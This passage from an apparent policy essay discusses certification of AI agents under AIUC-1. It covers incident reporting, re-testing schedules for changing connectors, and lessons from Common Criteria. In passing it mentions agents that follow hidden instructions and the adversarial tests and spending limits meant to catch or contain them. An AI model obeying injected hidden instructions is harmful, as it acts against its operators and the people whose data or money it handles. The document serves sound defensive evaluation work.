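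Incident reports are more useful if everyone describes incidents the same way. AIUC suggests recording the source of the failure, the consequences, the time to detection and the control that limited the damage. If a particular model followed a hidden instruction, the certifier could then find and test other certified agents that use the same model. EU law already requires manufacturers to report exploited flaws in their products, but an agent can make a harmful mistake without any such flaw.

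Re-testing only once a year would leave many certificates out of date. PromptArmor found that 37% of connectors had changed within six weeks. As a rough estimate, if connectors kept changing at that rate and each was equally likely to change, about 37% would be the same after a quarter and only about 2% (0.63^(52/6)) after a year. The true shares are likely to be higher, because some connectors probably change often and others hardly ever, but a fixed schedule would still miss many changes.

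AIUC recommends repeating only the affected tests if the operator can show that the change leaves the rest of the system alone. In practice this could mean:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new version of the protocol library | Conformance tests and login tests |
| A new or altered tool | Attacks on that tool and on combinations that include it |
| A higher spending limit | Tests of the limit and of approval by staff |
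| A new partner agent | Tests of what data can pass between the two |
| A new model | All adversarial tests, because any response may change |

### Lessons from Common Criteria

Common Criteria, an international standard from the 1990s, offers evidence on whether this kind of certification is worthwhile. Under the standard, licensed laboratories evaluate the security of products such as operating systems and smart cards.

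Its evaluations could take a year or more and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the American programme had uncovered flaws and improved some vendors' development practices, but lacked the measurements to show how effective it was. A certification scheme for agents could avoid this problem by publishing how often certified and uncertified agents fail, adjusted for how much each agent does.

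Certification can also give false assurance, even after a demanding evaluation. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec et al., 2017) showed that a widely used code library from the chip maker Infineon generated weak cryptographic keys, so an attacker could work out some private keys from the public ones. The flaw had gone unnoticed since at least 2012, even though chips with it had passed Common Criteria evaluation at a high level.

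Other misunderstandings come from a certificate's assumptions. Windows 2000 received its certificate in 2002 under a profile meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community", which poorly described the internet's users. An agent certificate could be just as misleading if the tester assumed that all other agents were honest. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows an audit covered, and to see the latest quarterly results. An agent could make some of these checks automatically if certificates listed the details in a standard format.

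Established companies have an advantage because they can spread the cost of certification over more sales and have more influence on the rules. KPMG, for example, joined the consortium that helps shape AIUC-1 when KPMG received its certificate. But the consortium also includes many companies that buy agents, so not all its members want easy tests. Small suppliers would be better off if conformance tests stayed free and expensive tests applied only to agents with access to sensitive data or large sums. Buyers could also accept equivalent evidence from any competent tester, as AIUC itself recommends.

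The objection about rapid model updates is harder to answer. A Common Criteria certificate applies to one version of a product. After a minor change, the vendor can extend the certificate to the new version by documenting why the change doesn't affect security, but a major change requires a new evaluation. This process works less well for agents, because nobody can show in advance that a new model will respond to hostile text as the old one did.

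Operators could keep the old model until the new one passes, but they would also keep any weakness that the new model fixes. They may not have that choice if the developer withdraws the old model early. Automated attacks can give an early result within days, and the operator can lower the agent's limits in the meantime. The limits need no new certificate when the model changes if ordinary code enforces them.
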